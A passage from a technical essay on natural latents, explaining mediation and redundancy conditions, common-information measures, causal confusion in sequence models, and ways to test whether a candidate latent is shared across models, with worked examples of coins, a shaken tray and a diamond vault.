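We can't tell from the records of A and O which calculation is right, because different causal relationships can produce the same probabilities. Suppose the bolt instead switched on a light in view of the camera, and O recorded the light. A and O could match just as perfectly, but forcing A=1 would then give O=1 every time. Choosing plans at random during training removes the ambiguity, because a random plan carries no information about thieves.

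The error also changes which latents exist. Suppose two cameras outside both show whether a thief is there. Under the second calculation, they share 1 bit, and the thief's presence is a natural latent between them. Conditioning on the guard bolting the door makes both cameras certain to show a thief. They then share no information, so the latent the owner wanted no longer exists.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) analysed this error in sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the ones before it. Such a model can learn to predict an expert's actions and then act by sampling from its own predictions. If it then conditions on those samples as though the expert had chosen them, it draws false conclusions about what the expert could see. The paper calls this self-delusion.

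They demonstrated it with a simulated gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knew the best arm chose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then played without being told which arm was best, making 20 choices in each of three runs. When it conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it mostly chose the best arm by the end of all three.

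Three runs are weak evidence, but simple arithmetic explains the result. An expert is six times as likely to choose an arm if it is the best one, and a pull of the best arm is a third as likely to go unrewarded as a pull of another arm. A model that mistakes its own choice for the expert's therefore doubles its odds that an arm is best each time it pulls that arm and gets no reward. If it treated the choice as its own, it would cut those odds to a third of their previous value.

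To avoid the error, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training alongside an expert who sees the hidden facts. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples its own, which goes into the history. Training scores the prediction against what the expert would have done at that point, and scores predicted observations against the actual ones. The model's own actions then add no information about the hidden facts, so it learns to treat them as interventions.

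This doesn't work with recordings alone, because the expert isn't there to respond to the histories that the model's own actions create. More recordings would not help, since a recording with the same actions may come from a situation with different hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem that needs assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

The same applies to language models, whose own words are actions. One of their examples is an imagined fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its guess as evidence. They expect the effect to be small when the text the model didn't write is informative enough to settle the question.

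### Predictive state representations

An older method, called predictive state representations, defines a hidden state from P[Observations|Actions] alone, provided that the actions count as interventions. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed it in 2001. A test is a sequence of future actions with a particular observation after each one, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if someone takes those actions. Two histories lead to the same state if they give the same prediction for every test. The state is the set of all these predictions, so defining it requires no unobserved objects.

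There are infinitely many tests, but the predictions for a few may determine the rest. The possibly flawed diamond is again an example, with its 0.5 chance of a flaw and a camera that is right 90% of the time. The owner can either watch the next frame or swap the diamond for another from the same supply and then watch. Let q be the probability that the next frame shows a flaw if the owner just watches. At first q is 0.5. It rises to 0.82 after one frame that shows a flaw, and to 0.89 after two. Whatever the history, the probability that the next two frames both show a flaw is q − 0.09, and the probability of seeing a flaw after a swap is 0.5. One can also calculate the prediction for every other test from q, so q is the state.

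If a model with n hidden states can produce the distribution, at most n tests are enough to predict the rest, because the prediction for any other test is a fixed weighted sum of the predictions for those tests. Researchers have since looked for closely related quantities, called belief states, inside transformer networks.

This approach treats the history as one observable and the future as the other. Given the state, the history doesn't improve predictions of the future. But q differs from the diamond's condition because it depends on which frames happened to show a flaw. Nobody could work out its exact value from future frames alone, so it is not a natural latent. In a real vault, the state would also combine predictions about the diamond, the wall and the lamp in a single list, with nothing to mark which numbers concern the diamond.

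### Recovering a model from a system that only acts

Some systems choose actions without ever giving a probability for an observation. They may still contain a world model, although the term is loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have applied it to models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it to mean an approximation to the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action. They prove that one can extract such a model from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

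Suppose a questioner wants to know how likely a lever is to open a door. The questioner offers the agent two goals and lets it choose one. Both involve pulling the lever 100 times, resetting the door after each pull. One requires the door to open at most r times, and the other requires more than r. Each goal also specifies a different first action, so the agent's first move reveals which one it has chosen. When r is small the agent should choose "more than r", and when r is large it should choose "at most r". The questioner repeats the offer with different values of r. A perfect agent switches at about the median number of openings, so if it switches near 30, the lever opens the door about 30% of the time.

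For an imperfect agent, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, in any goal the agent can handle. For each such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. Increasing n to 10,001 reduces this bound to 0.0068. The bound is larger relative to P when events are rare. If P is 0.001, the bound for n = 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times P, so an agent could meet the conditions without having learned that the event is possible.

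The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must see the whole state, choose without randomness, and plan ahead. Richens and colleagues show that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at immediate goals.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. Even so, the average error was low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as one would expect from the bound.

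*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, so that it also covers agents that see only part of the state and agents that randomise their actions. Agents that randomise must therefore still learn about their environment, though for them the theorem requires δ to be below one half and guarantees somewhat lower accuracy.

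The basic procedure recovers the real probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that assumes the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. An owner who wants to know what the agent expects needs this variant, because the same procedure then returns the agent's model, with the same error bound, even if that model is wrong.

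Neither version finds new variables. The questioner has to specify the states in advance, so the description must include "the diamond is in the vault" before anyone can ask for its probability. The recovered model also leaves some causal questions open. If two parts of the state change in the same step, the probabilities usually fit either one causing the other, and an agent can pursue its goals perfectly without knowing which. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) indicates that an agent does need causal knowledge to adapt to changes in the environment itself.

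### Videos without recorded actions

Most video comes with no record of anyone's actions. Latent action models are designed to infer them by compressing the change from one frame to the next into a short code, which should be enough to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one. If actions cause most of the changes, the code should represent the action.

Other things change too, and Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyse what the code then captures. They use a linear model simple enough to study mathematically and find a connection with principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which data vary most. Suppose the vault's crane causes 1 unit of variance in the pixels and passing shadows cause 4. A principal component analysis that keeps only one number would record the shadows. The analysis supports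 cleaning the data, altering the training videos in ways that discourage the code from recording noise, and training the code to predict actions as well.

Even a noise-free code would not be a plan the owner could carry out. The model calculates the code from a frame that has already appeared, so the code may include an action's consequences as well as the action. It also doesn't record whether a change came from the crane, which the owner can command, or from a thief carrying in a screen, whom the owner can't.

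## Stating the conditions: mediation and redundancy

Given a distribution and two pieces of observation, X₁ and X₂, we can state conditions a latent must meet to guarantee that anyone with the same predictions also has it. Wentworth and Lorell use two.

**Mediation** means that the pieces are independent of each other once one knows the latent:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ]

Such a latent is a mediator, and it accounts for all the information the pieces contain about each other. If the condition fails, the remaining mutual information, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), measures how far it fails.

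**Redundancy** means that either piece alone is enough to work out the latent. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

If this fails, the errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one piece.

A **natural latent** satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell informally describe it as "all and only" the information that the pieces share. In their example, an artist draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to a friend, who adds his own purple lines. The green lines are the natural latent of the two pictures. The artist's whole picture would also be a mediator, but it wouldn't be redundant, because nobody could work out her purple lines from the friend's picture. Half of the green lines would be redundant, but they wouldn't be a mediator, because the pictures would still share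 the other half.

Temperature is the standard physical example. Suppose two small chunks of gas are some distance apart in a sealed box at equilibrium, and X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of the molecules in each. The chunks have the same temperature, so measuring either gives the temperature of both. Collisions have scrambled everything else, so once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help us predict the details of the other.

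Neither condition holds perfectly here. A cubic millimetre of helium at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, and their energy fixes the temperature only to within about two millionths of a degree. We can round the temperature so that both chunks nearly always give the same answer, but the chunks still share information in the digits we dropped. A latent can also be too precise. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if the latent is the exact count of each face in 1,000 rolls of a die, someone who knows it and sees 999 of the rolls can name the last one, so the rolls are not independent given the latent. They are independent given the die's bias, which contains less detail about the rolls.

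### An exact case

A ball sits in a tray with four compartments in a row, and a wall between compartments 2 and 3 divides the tray in half. X₁ is the ball's compartment before a long shake, and X₂ is its compartment afterwards. The ball is equally likely to start in any of the four compartments. After the shake, it is equally likely to be in either compartment on the side of the wall where it started.

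| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X₁ = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The natural latent is the side of the wall, which labels the block in the table. Either compartment number determines the side. Given the side, the two numbers are independent, since each of the four combinations has probability 1/4.

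X₂ has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing X₁ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it, so the pieces share 1 bit. The side of the wall also has an entropy of 1 bit, so it carries all of the shared information and nothing else.

Other latents fail one condition or the other. X₁ is a mediator, but it fails redundancy because knowing X₂ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it. A constant latent is trivially redundant, but it fails mediation because X₁ and X₂ still share 1 bit of information after conditioning on it.

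Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate natural latents of this kind wherever a process preserves one part of its state for a long time while thoroughly mixing the rest. The preserved part is then the natural latent between an early state and a late one.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

By the central theorem, if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ, even if the two latents come from different models. Wentworth and Lorell suggest picturing the mediator as the only pipe between X₁ and X₂. Anything one can learn from each end separately must have gone through the pipe, so one can also learn it by looking inside.

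To prove it, suppose that Λ has some particular value λ. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are both equal to Λ′, so they are certain to be equal to each other. For any value a that Λ′ might have,

P(Λ′ = a | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = a and f₂(X₂) = a | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = a | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = a | λ) = P(Λ′ = a | λ)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given λ, each value of Λ′ has probability 0 or 1. Therefore λ determines Λ′.

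A version of this survives when the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε_red1 and ε_red2 be the redundancy errors of Λ′ for the two pieces. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε_red1 + ε_red2

Two inequalities are enough to show this:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;Λ′|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁)

I(X₁;Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The top line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would resolve and the part that it would not. The line below it limits the first part to the information X₁ gives about X₂ once Λ is known, plus the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once X₂ is known. Substituting this limit into the top line gives the bound. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same result with diagrams, by attaching a copy of Λ′ to each piece and adding up the errors.

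In their worked example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. Let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The actual figure is about 0.041 bits.

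### Smallest, largest and unique

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator, because any other must contain at least as much information. In the tray, X₁ is a larger mediator with 2 bits. For the two chunks of gas, the full history of all the molecules between them would be a much larger mediator, and anyone who had it could work out the temperature.

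A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant latent and is therefore the largest redundant latent. For example, whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is a redundant latent, and the temperature determines it.

If two latents are both natural, each determines the other. They can differ only in their labels, as when one person calls the sides of the tray "left" and "right" and another calls them 0 and 1. When the conditions hold only approximately, knowing one latent leaves little uncertainty about the other.

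Uniqueness depends on how strict the redundancy condition is. In their 2023 version of the theory, Wentworth and Lorell required only that, once either piece has been seen, the other adds no information about the latent. That condition allows a latent to include irrelevant noise. One agent's latent could be a coin's bias, while another's could be the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. Neither piece gives any information about the rainfall, so the second latent still meets the condition. The two latents agree about the coin, but the first doesn't determine the second. The stricter condition excludes the rainfall because it can't be worked out from the flips.

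Wentworth and Lorell also take these results as a reason to expect different minds to settle on natural latents. Limited capacity, which Wentworth had used to explain why networks represent trees, favours the smallest mediator. A system that must still work when some of its inputs fail should rely on information available from several inputs. These expectations about training are plausible, but the theorem does not prove them.

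### Translating one agent's latent into another's

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, both of which are mediators. Alice doesn't know which mediator Bob uses, and she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of any mediator he might use. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

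If her latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines hers by the central theorem.

For the converse, suppose that Alice has the guarantee, which must cover every mediator Bob might use. X₁ is itself a mediator, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

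Without redundancy, one agent may be unable to work out another's latent from its own. In the tray example, suppose Alice's latent is the ball's starting compartment and Bob's is its final compartment. Both latents are mediators and both agents make the same predictions, but Bob's latent leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's. If Alice's latent is instead which side of the wall the ball is on, Bob can always work it out from his.

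The converse does need the assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator. A constant is a function of anything Bob might use, so without this assumption, a latent that contains no information could satisfy Alice's guarantee.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to changes in scientific theory as well as to people and machines. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory has hidden variables that explain all the dependence between those parts. Any natural latent of the old theory must then be a function of the new theory's hidden variables. A scientist could check whether a latent of the old theory is natural without knowing what the new theory will be.

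In the vault example, the theorem requires only that the owner's concept be redundant and that the predictor's variables form a mediator. If anyone could tell from either half of the footage alone whether the diamond has a flaw, then any set of variables that explains all the dependence between the halves determines whether it has one. Once a good enough screen covers the camera, the theorem doesn't guarantee that such variables determine whether the diamond is still in the vault, because nobody could tell from the later footage.

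### When an exact natural latent exists

Many distributions have no natural latent. If a latent is redundant, then f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty, which is a deterministic constraint between the pieces. In the tray, the constraint is that the ball stays on its side of the wall. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the pieces are independent given the value of such a constraint.

When X₁ and X₂ have finitely many values, we can look for a natural latent by listing the values of each in a column and drawing a line between any two that can occur together. A redundant latent must have the same value at both ends of every line, so it is constant across any group of values that the lines connect. The label of the group is therefore the largest redundant latent. If X₁ and X₂ are independent within each group, the label is a natural latent, and otherwise there is none.

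A shorter shake of the tray removes the natural latent. Suppose the ball stays in its compartment 80% of the time and otherwise moves to the other compartment on its side. The lines are the same as before, so the side of the wall is still the largest redundant latent. But the pieces now share 1.278 bits, of which the side explains only 1.

Information theorists studied both conditions long before Wentworth and Lorell combined them. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the largest variable that one can compute from each of them alone, which is the largest redundant latent. *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the documentation for the software library dit, introduces the idea as a game in which isolated players know the joint distribution but each see only one of the variables. The common information is what the players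 could all write down without risk of disagreeing.

Braun, Jain and colleagues (2015) recount in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* that Aaron Wyner introduced common information in 1975 as a measure of the dependence between two variables. It is the least information about the observables, I(X₁,X₂;Λ), that any exact mediator Λ can carry. They study it as a lower bound on the logarithm of the nonnegative rank. For a table of probabilities, the nonnegative rank is the smallest number of values that a mediator can have.

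*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects these quantities to natural latents. The Gács–Körner common information is never more than the mutual information, because any variable that can be computed from either piece alone is part of what the pieces share. Wyner's common information is never less than the mutual information, because a mediator must contain all the information they share. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal.

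The table gives the figures in bits for the tray, the two video frames of a possibly flawed diamond, and two flips of a coin of unknown bias.

| Pieces | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray, long shake | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tray, short shake | 1 | 1.278 | 1.706 |
| Two frames of the diamond | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| Two flips of the coin | 0 | 0.082 | 0.430 |

Wyner's simplest mediator for two fair bits is a hidden bit like the one behind the two sensors. If each observed bit misreports the hidden bit with probability a, and the observed bits disagree with probability d, then 2a(1 − a) = d. The diamond's frames disagree 18% of the time, so a is 10%, and the simplest mediator is the diamond's condition as seen by a camera that is right 90% of the time. By Wyner's measure, the model with a diamond is therefore simpler than the model whose latent is a copy of frame 1,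 which carries a full bit. But the diamond's condition is still not a natural latent of two frames.

The zeros in the Gács–Körner column have a common cause, which came up in the comments under the 2023 post. Wentworth and Lorell had written that an exact natural latent requires some combinations of values to have zero probability, unless the observables are all independent. This puzzled a reader, since adding a little noise seemed enough to make every combination possible. Wentworth and Lorell replied that, in the gas example, if one chunk implies a temperature of 10°C, the probability that another implies 20°C must be close to zero, or the chunks would not agree on the temperature.

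The reader tried to prove the general claim and couldn't, so they supplied an argument, which needs only the weaker redundancy condition of 2023. If x₁ and x₂ can occur together, then

P[Λ | x₁] = P[Λ | x₁, x₂] = P[Λ | x₂]

because neither piece adds anything about Λ to the other. If every pair of values can occur, these probabilities must be the same for all values of both pieces. The latent then has nothing to do with the observables, and it can be a mediator only if they were independent already. The reader accepted this.

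Exact zeros are hard to verify from data, since a combination that has not occurred yet may just be rare. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues generalize the Gács–Körner quantity to a measure that can be estimated from samples.

### Two flips of a coin

Even an ordinary hidden cause can fail to be a natural latent when the pieces are too small. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it twice. The probability of two heads is the average of the squared bias, which is 1/3. Two tails also have probability 1/3, and each mixed result has probability 1/6.

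Seeing one flip gives information about the other, because a head makes it more likely that the coin favours heads. Each flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing one leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the other, so they share 0.082 bits. All of this shared information comes from the bias, so the flips are independent once the bias is known.

But a redundant latent, which is a function of each flip, would have to be constant. A head on the first flip can occur with a head or a tail on the second, so f₂(heads) and f₂(tails) must both equal f₁(heads). f₁ is constant by the same argument. A constant latent leaves all 0.082 bits unexplained.

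The same predictions also fit a different hidden variable. Suppose there are only two kinds of coin, equally common, one landing heads 21.1% of the time and the other 78.9%. All four results have the same probabilities as before. An agent who believes in a continuous range of biases and an agent who believes in two kinds of coin would agree about any pair of flips, but neither could translate its latent into the other's. Seeing one flip leaves 0.744 bits of uncertainty about which kind of coin was flipped.

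If the hidden cause affects many observations, grouping them into larger pieces solves the problem, as it did for the loaded die. One frame leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the diamond's condition, but five frames leave only 0.043. If each piece consists of five frames, every exact mediator between the pieces must determine the diamond's condition to within 0.086 bits. This applies even to a model that has no diamond and draws each frame from the frames before it, because the first five frames are then a mediator and they nearly determine the diamond's condition. The two models of a pair of frames could not be reconciled, but with ten frames, any model that makes the same predictions contains the diamond in the sense that its exact mediators carry nearly all the information about the diamond's condition.

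A reader of the 2023 post raised a related worry, that redundancy allows only universal generalisations. In the reader's example, women may be nicer than men on average, but nobody could discover this by meeting one woman and one man. Wentworth and Lorell replied that only the average must be stable. In a large sample with about as many women as men, leaving out any one person hardly changes the average for either group. A latent that could be worked out from any single person would have to be close to a universal generalisation, though with much tighter error bounds. For statistical facts, the pieces therefore have to be groups of people.

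### Testing the assumptions

The translation theorem rests on three assumptions about the agents, and each of them can fail.

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about everything else, including what a third camera will show. Their agreement on X₁ and X₂ must be exact, because agents who only nearly agree may have very different natural latents, as with the broken communication channel.

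Alice and Bob must also divide the observations in the same way. Suppose Bob describes the tray after a long shake by the starting compartment X₁ and by whether the final compartment is odd or even. Together, these two facts still determine both compartments, but they are independent. A constant is therefore a natural latent for Bob's division, and nobody can work out Alice's latent, the side of the wall, from a constant.

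A commenter's doughnut example shows that a division can also hide something the pieces have in common. Someone takes a doughnut from each of three boxes every day. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. If the ratios are unknown, a mediator has to include the flavour ratio that boxes 1 and 2 share, and doughnuts from box 3 give no information about it. So there is no natural latent over all three boxes, even though they share a size ratio.

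One suggestion was to treat size and flavour as separate variables, which does recover the size ratio. But with enough freedom to split variables, one could find something in common even among 200 each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. This is the same problem as with the grey, three-legged dogs. Another suggestion was to start from small regions of space and time, because an agent's sensors are always in particular places. This seems a sensible default for cameras, but it would not separate a doughnut's size from its flavour.

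The remaining assumption is that each agent's latents explain all the dependence between the pieces. An agent may instead have hidden variables that explain only some of it, and predict the rest directly, for example by copying part of one frame into the next. Such variables need not determine a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell think one would normally want a model's hidden variables to explain all the dependence, but that is a standard for someone building a model, and a trained network may not meet it.

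Another commenter thought mediation was too strong a condition, for two reasons. The first concerns the gas. If one side of a room was warmer before the temperatures evened out, the molecules can be in far fewer arrangements than the final temperature and pressure allow. With deterministic physics and unlimited computing power, one could therefore find further correlations between distant chunks. This is correct, but, as with the billiard balls, it doesn't affect a predictor that cannot keep track of those correlations. It would affect a predictor that could track some of them, but that predictor would also disagree with people about the gas, so the theorem's assumption of equal predictions would already have failed.

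The commenter's other reason is harder to answer. People in the same group, such as children, resemble one another in ways that people in general do not. A latent that made all individuals independent would have to include the features of every such group, which is far more than anyone means by "human". If the pieces are large random samples of people, each sample reveals the features of the common groups, so the latent may well be natural. But that single latent then contains what we mean by "human", "child" and many other words. The theorem guarantees that another agent with the same predictions has the same latent, but that agent may divide it into different concepts than we do.

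## Testing a candidate latent when the conditions hold only approximately

A candidate latent can come from a direction in a network's activations or from a person's guess about what the footage has in common. Either way, a rule P[Λ|X] assigns it a value given both pieces of observation. To test the candidate, we draw many pairs of pieces from the predictor's distribution, apply the rule to each pair, and estimate the mediation error I(X₁;X₂|Λ) and the redundancy errors H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂).

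We also need to compare any error with I(X₁;X₂), the information that the pieces share. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias share only 0.082 bits, so a constant latent passes any test with a tolerance of 0.1 bits, although it contains no information about the coin.

### Latents to beat

A constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ are candidate latents for every distribution. Harwood and Gillen (2026) calculate their total errors in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*: I(X₁;X₂) for the constant, H(X₁|X₂) for the copy of X₁, and H(X₂|X₁) for the copy of X₂. Another candidate is interesting only if its total error is well below all three.

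The example of the possibly flawed diamond shows how much grouping frames into larger pieces can change the comparison. All errors here are in bits.

| Pieces | Candidate | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame each | Diamond's condition | 0 | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.94 |
| One frame each | Constant | 0.32 | 0 and 0 | 0.32 |
| One frame each | Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 and 0.68 | 0.68 |
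| Five frames each | Diamond's condition | 0 | 0.043 and 0.043 | 0.086 |
| Five frames each | Constant | 0.92 | 0 and 0 | 0.92 |
| Five frames each | Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 and 2.39 | 2.39 |

The diamond's condition does worse than a constant when each piece is a single frame, but its total error is less than a tenth of the constant's when each piece has five frames.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a 2024 post, leaves open whether low conditional entropy means that some function of the observables usually gives the latent's value. It does for a latent with finitely many values, because the best guess from X₁ is wrong with probability at most H(Λ|X₁)/2, where entropy is measured in bits. But a latent that can usually be guessed correctly may still have high conditional entropy. Suppose a latent is blank 99% of the time and otherwise copies a million random bits that only X₁ contains.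 Someone who sees only X₂ can guess "blank" every time and be right 99% of the time, but the redundancy error is about 10,000 bits.

### A thousand flips of a coin

We can calculate everything for Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips. The candidate is again the first batch's median, the side that came up more often, and the only redundancy error arises when we predict it from the second batch.

Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of heads in the two batches. N₂ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and given N₂,

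P[N₁|N₂] = C(1000, N₁) × B(N₁ + N₂ + 1, 2001 − N₁ − N₂) / B(N₂ + 1, 1001 − N₂)

Here C(1000, N₁) is the number of ways to choose which N₁ flips are heads, and B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. Adding up the probabilities for N₁ below 500 gives the chance that tails had the majority. If the second batch has 500 heads, heads and tails are equally likely to have the majority in the first, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. With 520 heads the uncertainty is 0.68 bits, with 550 it is 0.09, and with 600 it is less than 0.0001. The average over all 1,001 possible values of N₂ is 0.058 bits.

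Wentworth and Lorell check this figure with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range contains 6% of the possible biases, and each leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is up to about 0.06 bits.

The mediator theorem limits how much uncertainty about the majority remains once the bias is known. Its general form uses the larger redundancy error for both pieces, which gives a bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately gives the tighter bound of 0.058 bits.

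The majority is nearly redundant, but it is still not a natural latent. The batches share about 3.88 bits, because each one gives a much more precise estimate of the bias than just "above or below one half". The second batch supplies 0.94 bits about the majority, so the majority explains only about a quarter of what the batches share, and 2.94 bits of dependence remain once it is known.

A better candidate divides the range of biases into about 20 intervals and records which one contains the first batch's fraction of heads. The intervals are roughly 0.08 wide near one half and narrower towards 0 and 1. This candidate leaves about 0.52 bits of dependence between the batches, and the second batch leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the interval. The total is 1.24 bits, about a third of the 3.88 bits for the constant. Narrower intervals would explain more of the dependence but be harder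 to predict from the second batch.

Longer batches allow narrower intervals, but the total error of the best division of this kind stays near 1.24 bits however many flips there are. The shared information grows by half a bit each time the batches double in length, so a tester who looked only at the error would miss the improvement.

### Averages that reveal too much

The exact fraction of heads is a poor stand-in for the bias, even though the two are very close, because the exact count and the other flips together determine the missing flip, as they did for the die. In 1,000 flips of Carol's coin, the last flip shares 0.28 bits of information with the other 999. Conditioning on the bias reduces this to zero, but conditioning on the exact count raises it to 0.72 bits, more than doubling the dependence the count was supposed to explain.

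Using larger pieces does not help if the candidate is the exact number of heads in both batches together. Someone who knows that this total is 1,203 and that the first batch had 611 heads can work out that the second had exactly 592. The mediation error is 5.09 bits, more than the 3.88 bits the batches originally shared, and each batch leaves 6.09 bits of uncertainty about the total. Wentworth and Lorell say the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point. The low-order digits of the average contain a lot of information about individual rolls, and the small uncertainty in a real estimate of the bias keeps that information out.

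For the vault, the average brightness of all the frames, stored to full numerical precision, would be a bad candidate for the same reason. Rounding it helps. We can also compute the candidate from one piece only, because a function of X₁ alone can never increase the dependence:

I(X₁;X₂|f(X₁)) = I(X₁;X₂) − I(f(X₁);X₂)

### Information that no piece has alone

Suppose the vault has a lock with two dials, each set to 0 or 1 independently at random, and the lock opens only if the dials differ. The candidate latent is whether they differ, which is their exclusive-or. Either dial alone reveals nothing about it, so both redundancy errors are 1 bit, the largest they could be. The mediation error is also 1 bit, since anyone who knows whether the dials differ can work out one from the other. The exclusive-or correctly fails the test because the dials have nothing in common, although the owner may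 well want to know whether the lock is open.

A commenter on the theory argued that many everyday concepts are like the lock. One arm of a precision-built nanomachine might be in the same position whether the machine is extracting material or travelling, so what the machine is doing is a property of the whole arrangement. The commenter considered using video, since each moment of a long recording might reveal the activity, but thought this gave up too much because emergent properties seem to be properties of an arrangement at a single time.

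The reply from the theory's side conceded most of this. Requiring that the latent be recoverable from any single piece is too strict for most everyday concepts, but requiring only that it be recoverable with any one piece missing is too lenient, because a dog is still recognisable after losing far more than one atom. A condition in between might require that most random 2% samples of the atoms be enough to recover the latent. The obvious version fails because one can encode information so that any 2% of the variables reveal it but any smaller set reveals nothing. The reply suggested that such encodings need enormous variables, so limiting the size of the variables might exclude these encodings.

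That hope looks mistaken, because Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme needs only small pieces. Suppose the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree 19 whose other coefficients are random modulo the prime 1,009, and each of 1,000 pieces contains the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any 20 pieces then determine the secret, but any 19 give no information about it, and each piece contains only about 10 bits.

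Grouping the pieces into two blocks of 500 makes the secret redundant, but the secret is still not a natural latent. Either block determines the whole polynomial, which has about 200 bits, and the secret alone leaves about 190 of them unexplained. Larger pieces therefore let the test find jointly held information, but mixed with everything else that the grouping made redundant, so the objection remains open.

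### Estimating the errors from samples

For real video, we have to estimate the errors, and some obvious methods give badly wrong answers. Suppose we collect 10,000 pairs of frames and no frame occurs twice. If we estimate probabilities by counting, each frame appears with only one value of the candidate, so the estimate of H(Λ|X₁) is zero, even if the candidate is a coin flip unrelated to the video.

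A safer method is to train a model to predict Λ from X₁ and measure its average log loss on pairs it has not seen. Apart from sampling error, this loss cannot be lower than H(Λ|X₁), so a weak model can make a latent look worse than it is, but not better.

Mutual information is harder to estimate, because calculating it from counts gives too large a figure when the true value is small. Two independent variables with 32 values each appear to share about 0.07 bits in a sample of 10,000 pairs. If an irrelevant candidate divides the sample into ten groups of 1,000, the apparent information within each group is more than half a bit, so the candidate seems to create dependence. Shuffling one variable's values within each group destroys any real dependence, so the mutual information calculated after shuffling estimates how much of the original figure is spurious.

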